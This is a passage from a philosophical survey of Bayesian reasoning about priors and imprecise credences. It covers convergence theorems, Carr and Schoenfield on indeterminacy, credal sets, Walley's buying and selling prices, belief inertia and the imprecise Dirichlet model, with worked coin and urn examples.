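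Other theorems concern two people with different priors. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that, under certain conditions, each person will have a credence of 1 that evidence will bring their opinions together. This does not guarantee that their opinions will in fact converge. The theorem assumes that both people have coherent priors, update by conditionalisation and receive the same endless stream of evidence, which must be rich enough to tell the hypotheses apart. It also assumes that neither is dogmatic with respect to the other, meaning that they give zero probability to exactly the same propositions.

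Adding a third person, Cora, to the example of Ann and Ben shows what happens when these conditions fail. As before, Ann and Ben are certain that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. Ann gives each value a credence of 0.5, and Ben gives 0.4 a credence of 0.9. Cora is certain that the chance is either 0.4 or 0.5 and thinks both equally likely. The table shows each person's credence that the next toss will land heads, if 60 per cent of the tosses land heads.

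| Evidence | Ann | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 30 heads in 50 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Ten tosses slightly widen the gap between Ann and Ben, from 8 percentage points to about 10. A hundred tosses almost close it. If Ben had started with odds of a million to one in favour of the lower chance, though, he would have needed about 170 tosses just to think the two chances equally likely. The theorems set no limit on how long convergence takes. Cora's credences never converge with the others', because she gave the chance of 0.6 a credence of 0, and conditionalisation cannot raise a credence of 0.

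Neither Cora nor anyone else can fully follow the natural advice not to rule anything out. At most ten incompatible hypotheses can each have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. So you could put all the hypotheses with a positive credence into a single numbered list. Mathematicians have proved that no such list can include every endless sequence of heads and tails. As Eagle points out, an agent must therefore give almost all of these sequences a credence of 0 before she sees any evidence, so she cannot use evidence to choose which ones.

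The person watching the stranger has seen three objects and must price a ticket on the fourth. Even if everyone in the street would eventually agree about the bag, that doesn't help her choose a price now.

### Can a prior do without justification?

Some subjective Bayesians reply that priors don't need a justification. Howson argued in 2000 that conditionalisation solves the problem of induction, David Hume's question of how people can reason from the observed to the unobserved. Deductive logic shows which conclusions follow from which premises, without showing that the premises are true. Howson thought conditionalisation works the same way, with the prior as the premise and the new credences as the conclusion.

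De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, strengthens this idea and then argues that it fails. She strengthens it by drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that inquiry has to start from the beliefs people already have, including their "prejudices". On this approach, people need to justify only *changes* in their beliefs.

Her objection depends on what conditionalisation requires. One version of the rule demands only that an agent's old and new credences match, so it does not imply that an agent with a bad prior should adopt the new credences that follow from it. Howson needs a stronger version, on which anyone with a given prior ought to adopt the matching new credences once the evidence arrives. But conditionalising means keeping as much of the prior as the evidence allows, and de Canson thinks it makes no sense to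 insist on this while denying that there is anything to be said for the prior.

Suppose a woman watching the stranger picks a prior on a whim. It gives her a credence of 0.4 that the fourth object will be toothpaste, and a credence of 0.7 that the fifth will be toothpaste if the fourth is a toothbrush. The stranger then pulls out a toothbrush. Conditionalisation now requires a credence of 0.7 that the fifth will be toothpaste, but another prior she might have picked would have led to 0.5. Her only reason to prefer 0.7 is that it follows from the prior she picked, which is a poor reason.

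De Canson concludes that a Bayesian must either justify priors or give up conditionalisation as a general method of learning. Ramsey took the second option and recommended habits of thought that tend to produce true beliefs, such as matching credences to observed frequencies.

De Canson's argument is strong against anyone who regards their own prior as a mere prejudice. It is less effective against Eagle's permissivist, who thinks their standards are a good guide to the truth and so has a reason to keep them. De Canson could reply that thinking well of a prior does not justify it. But the permissivist does at least think well of their prior, which the woman in the street cannot say of a number she picked on a whim.

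### Carr on indeterminate requirements

White and the permissivists agree that there is a fact about which credences the evidence permits. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) describes a position between theirs, on which there may be no such fact.

Carr first considers the suggestion that someone facing the stranger should have a range of credences, because any single number would be arbitrary. She replies that a range is arbitrary too. If the only rational response is the range from 0.2 to 0.8, a defender of ranges has to explain why the upper limit is 0.8 and not 0.80001. The defender could permit both limits, but then a permissivist could just as well permit both 0.4 and 0.6. The defender could instead require the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the chance is unknown. But people hardly ever know chances exactly, so this rule would leave them with almost no definite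 opinions about anything uncertain.

He might also blur the edges of the range by giving some values more weight than others. Carr thinks these weights would only express how confident the agent is that each credence is the rational one. An agent with a precise credence in toothpaste can have that uncertainty too.

Carr then argues that even if the evidence fails to single out a number, it doesn't follow that an imprecise credence is obligatory. In her example, you promise someone 100 pounds if he wears neon yellow trousers to his lecture, and he turns up in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether you have to pay, but you are not obliged to pay in some indeterminate way, such as by hiding the money somewhere near him. Similarly, rationality might require one precise credence in toothpaste even though it is indeterminate which one.

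On Carr's view, someone facing the stranger can have a precise credence while being unsure whether it is the rational one. That person might be 45 per cent confident of toothpaste, value the ticket at 45 dollars, and suspect that 30 or 60 per cent would have been a better response to the evidence. Carr doesn't recommend a number, because she thinks a rational person in this position withholds judgement about which credence is rational.

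The trousers example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that indeterminate evidence automatically requires an indeterminate belief. But the comparison has a weakness. You can only pay or not pay, and hiding the money is absurd because it does neither properly, whereas belief may allow a third option, which is to have no single credence in toothpaste. The example does not settle whether that state of mind is reasonable, which is the point in dispute.

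### Schoenfield on limited agents

Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, thinks that imprecise degrees of belief are reasonable for people, though not for a perfect reasoner. Her main example is a detective who is certain that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 accuse Smith, whose gun was the murder weapon, but Smith has an alibi. Jones left footprints at the scene, and a lie detector with 71 per cent accuracy points to him, but he has no criminal record. The detective has no idea who did it. She then learns that 69 witnesses accused Smith, not 68, and still has no idea.

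Schoenfield considers this reasonable, but no precise credence can represent it. If the detective's credence in Smith's guilt had been exactly 0.5, the extra witness would have raised it above 0.5, and she would now think Smith the more likely culprit. A set of probability functions can represent her attitude. Every function in the set assigns Smith's guilt a slightly higher probability than before, but some still assign it less than 0.5.

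A variation on the story causes trouble for this attitude. Suppose a fair coin decides which suspect goes into Cell 1 and which into Cell 2, and the detective doesn't see the result. If *s* is any probability that Smith is guilty, the probability that the culprit is in Cell 1 is:

½ × s + ½ × (1 − s) = ½

So her credence that the culprit is in Cell 1 should be exactly 0.5. A new witness looks into the cells and accuses the person in Cell 1, which should raise her credence a little. But tomorrow she will learn who is in Cell 1, and whichever suspect it is, one extra witness won't change her mind about him. She will again have no idea whether the culprit is in Cell 1. It seems she should adopt that attitude now, since her later self will know more.

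Schoenfield's solution is to distinguish what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. The evidence supports a precise credence, but people who cannot work it out may reasonably have an imprecise one. The detective should defer to her later self only if her later attitude will be the one the evidence supports. Tomorrow it won't be, because she will have to weigh the whole confusing file on Smith and Jones, whereas today's question is simple enough to answer exactly.

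This doesn't make Schoenfield a defender of Uniqueness, because she thinks the evidence may support several precise credences equally well, so two perfect reasoners could differ. She would let an ordinary person facing the stranger have only a vague opinion about toothpaste, but would expect a perfect reasoner with the same evidence to have a precise credence.

Schoenfield's argument is more convincing for the detective than for the bag. The detective has more evidence than she can process, so a better reasoner could plausibly reach an exact figure. Schoenfield thinks many supposed cases of missing evidence are like this. For example, you may have no idea whether an average of 24 men in Bulgaria stand on their heads on Sundays, but you know something about Bulgaria's population and about why people stand on their heads. Someone watching the stranger also knows a good deal about people, bags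 and toothpaste. Still, it is hard to see what calculation would turn that knowledge into 0.4 rather than 0.6, and Schoenfield does not describe one.

Schoenfield also considers a case in which evidence really is missing. Someone comes into existence, sees only a picture of an elephant and wonders whether there are at least seventeen elephants. Schoenfield thinks a perfect reasoner would be more confident that there are at least seventeen four-legged creatures, so the reasoner should not assign the range from 0 to 1 to both claims. That is a good reason to want some structure in the reasoner's beliefs, but Schoenfield acknowledges that intervals could provide it, such as 0.2 to 0.3 for the elephants and 0.4 to 0.5 for the four-legged creatures. She finds intervals no more plausible than exact numbers here, which leaves open whether a perfect reasoner would need an exact number.

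## Representing belief by a set of probabilities

Levi, Joyce and van Fraassen represent the beliefs of an agent facing the stranger by a *credal set*, a set of probability functions that van Fraassen calls a representor. Each function obeys the probability axioms and gives an exact value to every proposition the agent has an opinion about. Joyce pictures the functions as members of a committee, and the agent's opinions are whatever the members agree on. The agent is more confident of A than of B if every function gives A the higher value. If some functions give A the higher value and others give B the higher value, the agent doesn't rank them, which is different from thinking them equally likely.

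The *lower probability* of a proposition is the smallest value that any function in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. If the values for toothpaste range from 0.1 to 0.8, its lower probability is 0.1 and its upper probability is 0.8.

A credal set can arise even when the agent starts with precise credences. Suppose a builder has a credence of 0.7 that her timber will arrive by Monday and 0.6 that her permit will. She needs both to start work, and she has no idea whether the two are connected. The probability that both arrive cannot exceed 0.6, the smaller of the two. It cannot be less than 0.3 either, because 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3 and the excess over 1 has to be overlap. In general:

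max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

| What arrives by Monday | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber and permit | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Timber only | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Permit only | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

An objective Bayesian would choose the middle column, which has the most entropy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that any single choice assumes something about how the two events are related that the evidence doesn't support. For example, a credence of 0.42 that both will arrive implies that learning of the timber's arrival shouldn't change her credence in the permit, while a credence of 0.5 implies that the same news should raise it from 0.6 to 0.71.

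### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave "imprecise probabilities" their name, interpreted the two limits as prices. The lower probability gives the highest price an agent would pay for a bet, and the upper probability gives the lowest price at which she would sell it. For example, a ticket might pay 100 dollars if the builder can start on Monday. With an interval of 0.3 to 0.6, she would pay up to 30 dollars for the ticket and would sell it for 60 dollars or more. Between those prices she would neither buy nor sell.

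Selling the ticket for 60 dollars gains her 60 dollars if work doesn't start and loses her 40 dollars if it does. Buying a ticket on the opposite outcome for 40 dollars has the same results. So the upper probability of a proposition is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation.

An agent with a single credence of 0.42 in a claim has a single price, 42 dollars, for a bet that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true. Whatever price someone names, she is willing to take at least one side of the bet. Defenders of credal sets think that a person who suspends judgement should be able to turn down both sides.

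A gap between the prices doesn't prove that someone has an imprecise credence, though. As Carr points out, that inference assumes that anyone with a precise credence would maximise expected value. A cautious person with a credence of exactly 0.45 might also insist on buying low and selling high, as a used-car dealer does. Walley thought that most credal sets only partially describe an agent's dispositions to bet, so the builder's prices of 30 and 60 dollars might just reflect how far she has got in working out her opinion.

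### What the intervals leave out

A set of probability functions contains information that the intervals derived from it leave out. Two propositions can have the same interval without being equally likely. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, black and yellow each have an interval from 0 to 2/3, but every function in the set makes one colour more probable than the other, except those that give both 1/3. The intervals for black and yellow also don't show that the two colours together have a probability of exactly 2/3. Every function in the set gives that total, so a bet on black or yellow is not ambiguous.

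Intervals can also overlap when the ranking is clear. If "the next object is toothpaste" has an interval of 0.1 to 0.8, then "the next object is toothpaste and this fair die won't land on six" has one of about 0.08 to 0.67. Every function in the set gives the first proposition a higher probability than the second, but a reader can't tell this from the intervals alone.

### Evidence that points nowhere in particular

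Joyce's main reason for using sets is that they suit some kinds of evidence. Elga quotes him as calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The philosopher Scott Sturgeon has a slogan for the underlying idea: "evidential precision begets attitudinal precision", and likewise for imprecision. The argument runs as follows:

1. A belief should be as specific as the evidence for it, and no more.
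2. Some evidence, such as the evidence about the bag, is unspecific.
3. Any single probability function expresses a highly specific opinion.
4. So in such cases the belief should not be a single probability function.

Joyce supports the third premise with the coin of unknown bias. A uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads makes every number of heads in a hundred tosses equally likely, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. This exceeds the probability of rolling a one with a fair die, 1/6, by 1/606. Joyce asks whether anyone really thinks that knowing nothing about the coin makes it a mistake to bet on the die instead.

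Carr answers that a person with the uniform prior can be unsure whether her evidence justifies it, and so unsure whether betting on the die would be a mistake. This partly answers the objection. But Carr's most conservative advice still tells her to bet according to her credence, so she would back the coin over the die for the same prize, regardless of her doubts. This will not reassure anyone who finds that choice absurdly confident.

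The first premise is the weaker one. Lyon finds it highly plausible and assumes it, but knows of no argument for or against it. A belief doesn't have to share every feature of the evidence behind it. A detective, for example, can base a firm belief on a faint footprint. The premise therefore needs a reason why a belief must match its evidence in precision. It also fits some kinds of evidence better than others. If we learn that a coin's chance of heads is between 2/3 and 1, our evidence is unspecific but has definite limits, so an interval matches it. Evidence that the chance is "about 2/3" is specific but vague, and no interval with sharp ends matches it.

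The argument can lead to extreme results if followed strictly. For the coin of unknown bias, Joyce would include every chance the evidence allows, which may mean every value from 0 to 1, a *vacuous* credence. An agent with this credence would pay nothing for a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads, and would sell it for no less than 100 dollars. Walley considered this an appropriate model of complete ignorance but not a very useful one, partly because a vacuous credence can stay vacuous however much evidence comes in. He preferred nearly vacuous sets for practical work.

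### Weight and balance

Keynes noted that new evidence may shift the balance either way but always adds to the weight, which is the amount of evidence. (Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's original phrase, "weight of argument", because lawyers often use "weight of evidence" to mean balance.) Joyce argues that a state of belief should reflect both balance and weight, and that a single number reflects only balance. On his view, a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses calls for a credence at or near 0.5, while the coin of unknown bias calls for a wide range around 0.5.

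A precise Bayesian can reply that her credences already reflect much of this difference, because the first credence is more resilient than the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but adds that resilience gives an agent who maximises expected value no reason to prefer betting on the well-tested coin. This counts against precise credences only if that preference is reasonable, which people dispute in the case of Ellsberg's urns.

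The idea that a wide interval means little evidence also implies that the interval should never widen as evidence accumulates, but it can. Lyon describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportions. Your credence that a randomly drawn ball is blue runs from 0 to 0.7. A usually trustworthy friend says that there are between 30 and 60 blue balls, which narrows the range to 0.3–0.6. Then a more trustworthy friend convinces you that the first was lying, and the range widens again to roughly 0–0.7. You have more evidence than when you started, but the interval is no narrower.

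Conflicting witnesses cause a similar problem. If two equally reliable people have examined a coin, and one reports a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails, you may have plenty of evidence but still end up with a wide interval. Walley tentatively suggested measuring the weight of evidence by the width of the interval, but these cases count heavily against the suggestion. At most, a credal set can distinguish well-supported credences from poorly supported ones in some cases, such as Joyce's two coins.

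### A quantity and its reciprocal

The paradoxes of the principle of indifference also provide an argument for sets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, builds it from three claims:

1. Someone who is agnostic about a quantity is also agnostic about its reciprocal, since the two are symmetrically related.
2. Someone who is agnostic about a quantity is not more confident that it lies in one range than in another range of the same width.
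3. A rational person can be agnostic about a quantity.

No single probability function is compatible with all three claims. Climate scientists, for example, can describe the same feature of a cloud by how long ice stays in it or by how fast the ice falls. Suppose a researcher knows only that ice takes between one and two hours to fall through a cloud. By the second claim, she must spread her credence evenly over those times. The fall rate is then between 1/2 and 1 cloud per hour. It is above the midpoint, 3/4, only if the ice takes less than 80 minutes, which has probability 1/3. So she is twice as confident that the rate is below the midpoint as above it, which means she isn't agnostic about the rate.

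Chandler notes that the usual way of modelling agnosticism with sets avoids the contradiction. The credal set contains every distribution over the possible values, and a person is more confident of one range than another only if every distribution in the set gives the first a higher probability. For any two ranges that don't overlap, some distributions make the first more probable and others make the second more probable, so neither is ranked above the other under either description.

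However, this makes the researcher far too agnostic. Some of the functions put all their probability on times between 60 and 61 minutes, so she cannot be more confident that the ice takes between 61 and 120 minutes than that it takes between 60 and 61. A set of only two functions, one even over times and the other even over rates, would satisfy all three claims in this example. It gives a credence of 1/3 to 1/2 that the ice takes less than 80 minutes. But if she also wanted to be agnostic about the square of the time, she would need a third function, and further descriptions could require still more.

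A precise Bayesian would do best to reject the second claim. Having no evidence about how long ice stays in a cloud is different from treating every minute alike. If agnosticism is just a lack of evidence, it doesn't require equal confidence in ranges of equal width, and there is no contradiction for sets of probabilities to resolve. But she then needs some other way to say which precise credences count as agnostic.

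### Ties that survive a small improvement

The philosopher Mark Kaplan separates being indifferent between two options (having concluded that they are equally good) from being undecided (having reached no conclusion). Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two states, because an indifferent person should then prefer that option, while an undecided person may still have no preference.

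Suppose you have no preference between a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the stranger's next object is toothpaste and one that pays 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The coin prize then rises to 101 dollars, and you still have no preference. If you maximise expected value, no precise credence in toothpaste fits both responses. A credence of 0.5 would make you prefer the coin ticket after the rise, and any other would have given you a preference from the start. But if your credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the toothpaste ticket is worth anything from 10 to 80 dollars, and the coin ticket stays within that range when its value rises from 50 to 50.50 dollars. You would definitely prefer the coin ticket only if its prize rose above 160 dollars.

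This also answers economists who say that indecision can't be observed because people always end up choosing something. Someone who remains equally willing to pick either ticket after the bonus is added behaves differently from someone who is indifferent.

The pattern fits Schoenfield's detective, whose opinion of Smith and Jones didn't change when one more witness accused Smith. But it doesn't show that your credence is imprecise, because you might have a credence of exactly 0.43 in the toothpaste proposition and be unable to detect it. An extra dollar wouldn't help you choose then either, because you wouldn't know whether you already preferred the coin.

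### Undecided, or unable to tell?

The meaning of a credal set depends on Levi's distinction between a belief that has no exact value and one whose exact value the agent cannot discover. If the agent's belief has an exact value that she cannot discover, one function in the set is her real credence function, and the others are there only because she cannot rule them out. If her belief is indeterminate, meaning that it has no exact value, no function in the set is her real credence function. Lyon adds that the same person may have an indeterminate belief and poor insight into it.

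The philosopher Katie Steele observes that only indeterminate beliefs can justify the usual choices in Ellsberg's example. If the agent had a hidden precise credence in each colour, the rational choices would maximise expected value by those credences, and no single probability function recommends both the bet on red and the bet on black or yellow. So anyone who uses a credal set to defend those choices has to claim that the agent's beliefs really are indeterminate.

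Kaplan thinks that precision is sometimes the wrong goal, because someone with thin evidence who achieved it would be "not giving evidence its due". Precise Bayesians, by contrast, think that people should get as close to precision as their limited computing power and self-knowledge allow.

### Where should the range end?

In the builder's case, the limits of 0.3 and 0.6 can be calculated from her other credences. The stranger's bag provides no such basis for setting limits, so Carr's objection applies fully there. A range from 0.3 to 0.6 for toothpaste is as arbitrary as a credence of 0.45.

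Walley more or less conceded the point for sets meant to describe a belief completely. He acknowledged that choosing such a set takes the same fine discriminations as choosing a single function. Lyon has a better answer, which is that credal sets are imperfect models. People's credences are often vague, and any interval with exact ends misrepresents them slightly, as a sharp outline misrepresents a cloud. The exact ends are then a feature of the model, so nobody has to justify 0.6 over 0.61 as a fact about what to believe.

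A precise Bayesian could also call 0.45 a convenient model, but errors in a single number and errors in a range have different effects. If the right number is 0.55, using 0.45 reverses the answer to whether toothpaste is more likely than not. Using a range of 0.3 to 0.6 when the right one is 0.35 to 0.65 still leaves the question undecided. Moving one end of a range can create or remove a ranking, but reversing one takes a much larger mistake. This advantage is modest, and it doesn't show that the middle of the range deserves no more confidence than its edges.

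### Does everyone have a best guess?

Anthony DiGiovanni argues against the common view that a reasonable person should always have a best guess and act on it. One of his examples is whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might help less careful developers get ahead. He supposes that someone who has weighed these considerations has a credence from 0.45 to 0.65 that a pause would help. If forced to answer, she would say that it would. DiGiovanni allows that she may treat this inclination as evidence, but he denies that she must adopt the guess as her belief, because her credence can still be imprecise once she has taken that evidence into account.

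He also rejects the argument that precise credences lead to better decisions. Comparing decisions requires a standard for what counts as better. If that standard is higher expected value, the comparison already assumes precise credences.

An agent could turn the set back into one function by taking a weighted average, but DiGiovanni asks where the weights would come from. If she chooses them by intuition, she will usually find them as hard to settle as the original credence. If she gives every function equal weight, the answer depends on how she describes the problem. Suppose an event requires two independent steps, and she puts the probability of each step between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of the event is then between 0.04 and 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. But if she takes the midpoint for each step first, she gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. DiGiovanni adds that averaging hides that the agent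 could not weigh the considerations against each other.

Averaging can also remove a feature that every function shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two functions that both treat X and Y as independent. One gives each proposition a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their average gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each, but it gives their conjunction 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. A precise Bayesian need not object to this. If she is unsure which function is right, learning X makes her more confident in the function that gave X the higher probability, and therefore more confident in Y. Her credences about the tosses of a coin of unknown bias are linked in the same way, which allows her to use earlier tosses to predict later ones.

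The strongest evidence for DiGiovanni's critics comes from forecasts that have been checked against outcomes. Skilled forecasters give exact probabilities for murky geopolitical questions and do significantly better than chance. Their hunches evidently contain some information, even when they can't justify choosing one number over a slightly higher or lower one. If hunches about the pause are also informative, someone who keeps a wide range of probabilities is failing to use information she has.

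DiGiovanni replies that a good record on geopolitics may not carry over to the distant future, where nobody has a record and biases could push hunches in the wrong direction. That is a fair reason to let such hunches narrow the range only a little. But the person with a range from 0.45 to 0.65 has also relied on untested judgement to exclude 0.2 and 0.9. She needs to explain why that judgement can set the ends of the range but cannot narrow it further. DiGiovanni answers that general principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses, narrow the range but only so far, and he admits that no clean rule determines where they stop. His case is therefore strongest for questions like the bag, where most people have no hunch.

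### Permitted or required?

Some defenders of imprecise credences claim only that rational people *may* have them. Others, including Joyce and Kaplan, claim that some evidence *requires* them. Carr argues against the stronger claim, holding that a precise credence is always permissible.

The arguments differ on whether imprecision is required or only permitted. If beliefs must match the character of the evidence, imprecision is sometimes required. Kaplan's point about small improvements shows at most that it is reasonable to be undecided, not that it is wrong to make up your mind. Chandler's third claim is likewise only that a rational person *can* be agnostic about a quantity.

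The stronger claim, that imprecision is required, is also harder to defend if the endpoints can vary. A defender might say that several slightly different sets are all reasonable responses to the bag. Carr then asks why a set with two functions should be allowed and a set with only one forbidden. This problem doesn't arise if imprecision is merely permitted. On that view, the builder may assume that her timber and her permit are unconnected and settle on 0.42. On the stricter view, making that assumption would mean claiming to know something she doesn't.

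## How a set of probabilities responds to evidence

An agent with a credal set learns by conditionalising every function in it. She discards any function that gave her new evidence E a probability of 0, since conditionalisation has no answer in that case, and updates the rest one by one. Her new credal set contains the results:

new set = every p(· | E), for each p in the old set with p(E) > 0

The rule can work well. Suppose an agent's credal set contains Ann's prior, Ben's prior and every mixture of the two. Ann and Ben were both certain that a coin's chance of heads was either 0.4 or 0.6. The agent's credence in heads initially ranges from 0.42 to 0.50. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, both ends of the range are about 0.60.

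In other cases the rule has results that even some defenders of credal sets find awkward. A very wide credence may never narrow, however much evidence the agent collects (*belief inertia*). A precise credence may spread into a wide interval when she learns something (*dilation*).

### Why a vacuous credence stays vacuous

Suppose an agent has a vacuous credence in a hypothesis, so the functions in her set give it every value from 0 to 1. She then gets evidence that is nine times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Conditionalising multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by nine. The table shows how four of the functions change after this evidence and after a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence.

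| Probability before | After one piece of evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

All four probabilities rise, but the agent's credence still ranges from 0 to 1. Functions that started at 0 or 1 stay there, and the others still cover every value in between. For any value *r* in that range, the function that started at r / (9 − 8r) is now at *r*. For example, one that started at 0.1 is now at 0.5, and one that started at about 0.001 is now at 0.01. More evidence of this kind doesn't narrow the range, because the set always contains functions that started low enough to offset it.

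The same thing happens with a coin of unknown bias. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder imagines that 500 of 1,000 tosses land heads. An agent who began with a vacuous credence in heads would still have one, even though the tosses seem to be excellent evidence that the coin is very nearly fair.

Joyce accepts this. In a passage that Vallinder quotes, he writes that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some earlier view about how the data should change your beliefs. Seamus Bradley argues similarly in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) that if you know nothing about what A and B stand for, you can't say how confident you should be of B after learning A. A vacuous credal set reflects this kind of ignorance. For two coin tosses, it includes a function that gives heads-tails and tails-heads a probability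 of 0.49 each, and two heads and two tails only 0.01 each. On that function, a head on the first toss lowers the probability of a head on the second from 0.5 to 0.02.

Bradley adds that people are almost never this ignorant. Someone tossing a coin knows that one toss is much like another, which is a reason to exclude functions like that one. So his defence of inertia applies to an agent who has only meaningless labels, and it is also an argument against using a vacuous set for a coin.

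### Functions that change too slowly

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susanna Rinard concludes that a vacuous credence is never a legitimate state of belief. But banning vacuous credences does not prevent inertia. Joyce had mentioned, without endorsing, the idea of excluding extreme probability functions. Each function would have to start with a probability of heads between, say, 0.1 and 0.9, and give nonzero probability to every range of possible chances. Vallinder proves that if an agent keeps every function that meets these conditions, her credence will still cover the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever the tosses show.

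The problem comes from functions that change too slowly in response to evidence. For example, the prior Beta(89,500, 10,500) works like a record of 100,000 imaginary tosses, 89.5 per cent of them heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, its probability of heads falls only from 0.895 to 0.891. Other functions in the set work like records of a billion tosses or more.

A precise Bayesian who adopted any one of these Beta priors would eventually get close to the true chance. An agent with the whole set never does, because however many tosses she watches, the set still contains functions that have hardly changed. Vallinder also points out that a permissive precise Bayesian is at most *allowed* to adopt a very slow prior, whereas someone who thinks her set must contain every function compatible with her evidence is *required* to include all the very slow ones.

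To learn again, an agent has to limit both the ratio between a Beta prior's two parameters and their sum, which is the number of imaginary tosses. He suggests in passing that limiting the ratio would be enough, but this is a mistake. If neither parameter can be more than nine times the other, the starting probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and his theorem shows that this isn't enough for her to learn.

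### How far inertia spreads

Someone might accept inertia for a few strange coins and expect to learn normally about everything else. Vallinder argues that anyone who adopts credal sets for Joyce's reason cannot do so:

1. An agent's credal set should contain every function that her evidence doesn't rule out.
2. This must also apply to the set she would have with no evidence at all, because all her later sets come from it by conditionalisation.
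3. Without evidence, the requirements of rationality restrict only her *conditional* credences. The Principal Principle, for example, requires a credence of 0.3 in rain on the supposition that the chance is 0.3, but leaves open how probable that chance is.
4. So she starts with a vacuous credence in every proposition that could be either true or false.
5. Her credence in such a proposition will stay vacuous unless her evidence settles whether it is true or tells her something about its chance.

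In practice, she can't find out about chances either. To infer from a coin's symmetry that its chance of heads is 1/2, she has to know that the time of day and the size of the coin make no difference. That knowledge depends on physics, and her credence in any physical theory is vacuous too. She can't rely on an expert, because her credence that the person is an expert is also vacuous.

Vallinder concludes that the agent in his argument will have a vacuous credence in everything her evidence doesn't logically settle. His friend Jakob loves spicy food, and the two of them have eaten phaal, a very hot curry, together a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that Jakob will have phaal tonight seems too low, and 0.9 seems too high, but the agent can't exclude either. She can still make some comparisons, such as that four heads in a row are more likely than five.

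Nobody should accept this conclusion, and the first premise is the one to give up. A defender of credal sets can leave out some functions that the evidence doesn't strictly exclude, but she then goes beyond her evidence, which is what she accused precise Bayesians of doing. Vallinder thinks she can still say that precise Bayesians go much further than they need to. That is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that imprecise credences are permissible. If every useful set of beliefs goes beyond the evidence, how far to go seems to be a matter of judgement, and it is hard to show that using a single number is forbidden.

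### Deciding which functions to keep

Sarah Moss proposes that some requirements of rationality apply to a credal set as a whole and not to each function separately. This suits the problem of slow functions, because no particular number of imaginary tosses is clearly too many, and the problem comes from including functions with ever larger numbers. A rule for the whole set could require, for example, that an agent's credences in heads span no more than 0.1 after 1,000 tosses, though the choice of 0.1 would still need to be justified.

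Another remedy is to drop functions that predicted the evidence badly. In the simplest version, the agent drops any function that gave her evidence a probability below some threshold, such as 0.01. Vallinder objects that her final set can then depend on the order in which she learns things, and that she may be left with no functions at all. If a coin is tossed ten times, a function that treats it as fair gives any exact sequence of results a probability of 1/1,024. She would drop that function if she learned all ten results at once, but keep it if she learned them one at a time, since each result had a probability of 1/2. If five of the ten are heads, no opinion about the coin's chance of landing heads gives the exact sequence a probability above 1/1,024, so learning all the results at once would empty her set.

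She could instead keep every function that gave the evidence at least a hundredth of the probability that the most successful function gave it. This rule never empties the set. It would also remove Beta(89,500, 10,500) after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, because that prior made the result vastly less probable than a prior centred on 1/2 did. But the cut-off is again arbitrary. The strictest version, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1993, keeps only the functions that gave the evidence the highest probability. Under that version, if her set includes every opinion about the coin's chance, a single head would leave her certain that the coin always lands heads.

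The agent could also keep every function and give each one a weight that changes with the evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, functions that put the probability of heads near 1/2 would have nearly all the weight, even though the range would still run from 0 to 1. This restores learning, but an agent with numerical weights can average the functions into a single credence, and she needs a reason not to. Richard Bradley's variant avoids this problem because it only ranks the agent's judgements by confidence. She might be more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is between 0.6 and 1, without being able to say by how much.

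### Walley's model

The best-known way to build a nearly vacuous set is Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model*. (Dirichlet distributions extend the Beta family to more than two kinds of outcome.) For a coin, the set contains every Beta prior whose parameters add up to a fixed number, *s*. All the priors therefore contain *s* imaginary tosses and differ only in how many of those were heads. After *k* heads in *n* real tosses, the agent's credence in heads on the next toss runs from

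k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s)

The lower limit treats all the imaginary tosses as tails, and the upper limit treats them all as heads. The range is s / (n + s) wide, so it narrows as the number of real tosses grows.

| Heads | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 in 1 | 0.500 to 1 | 0.333 to 1 | 0.091 to 1 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.350 to 0.850 |
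| 700 in 1,000 | 0.699 to 0.700 | 0.699 to 0.701 | 0.693 to 0.703 |

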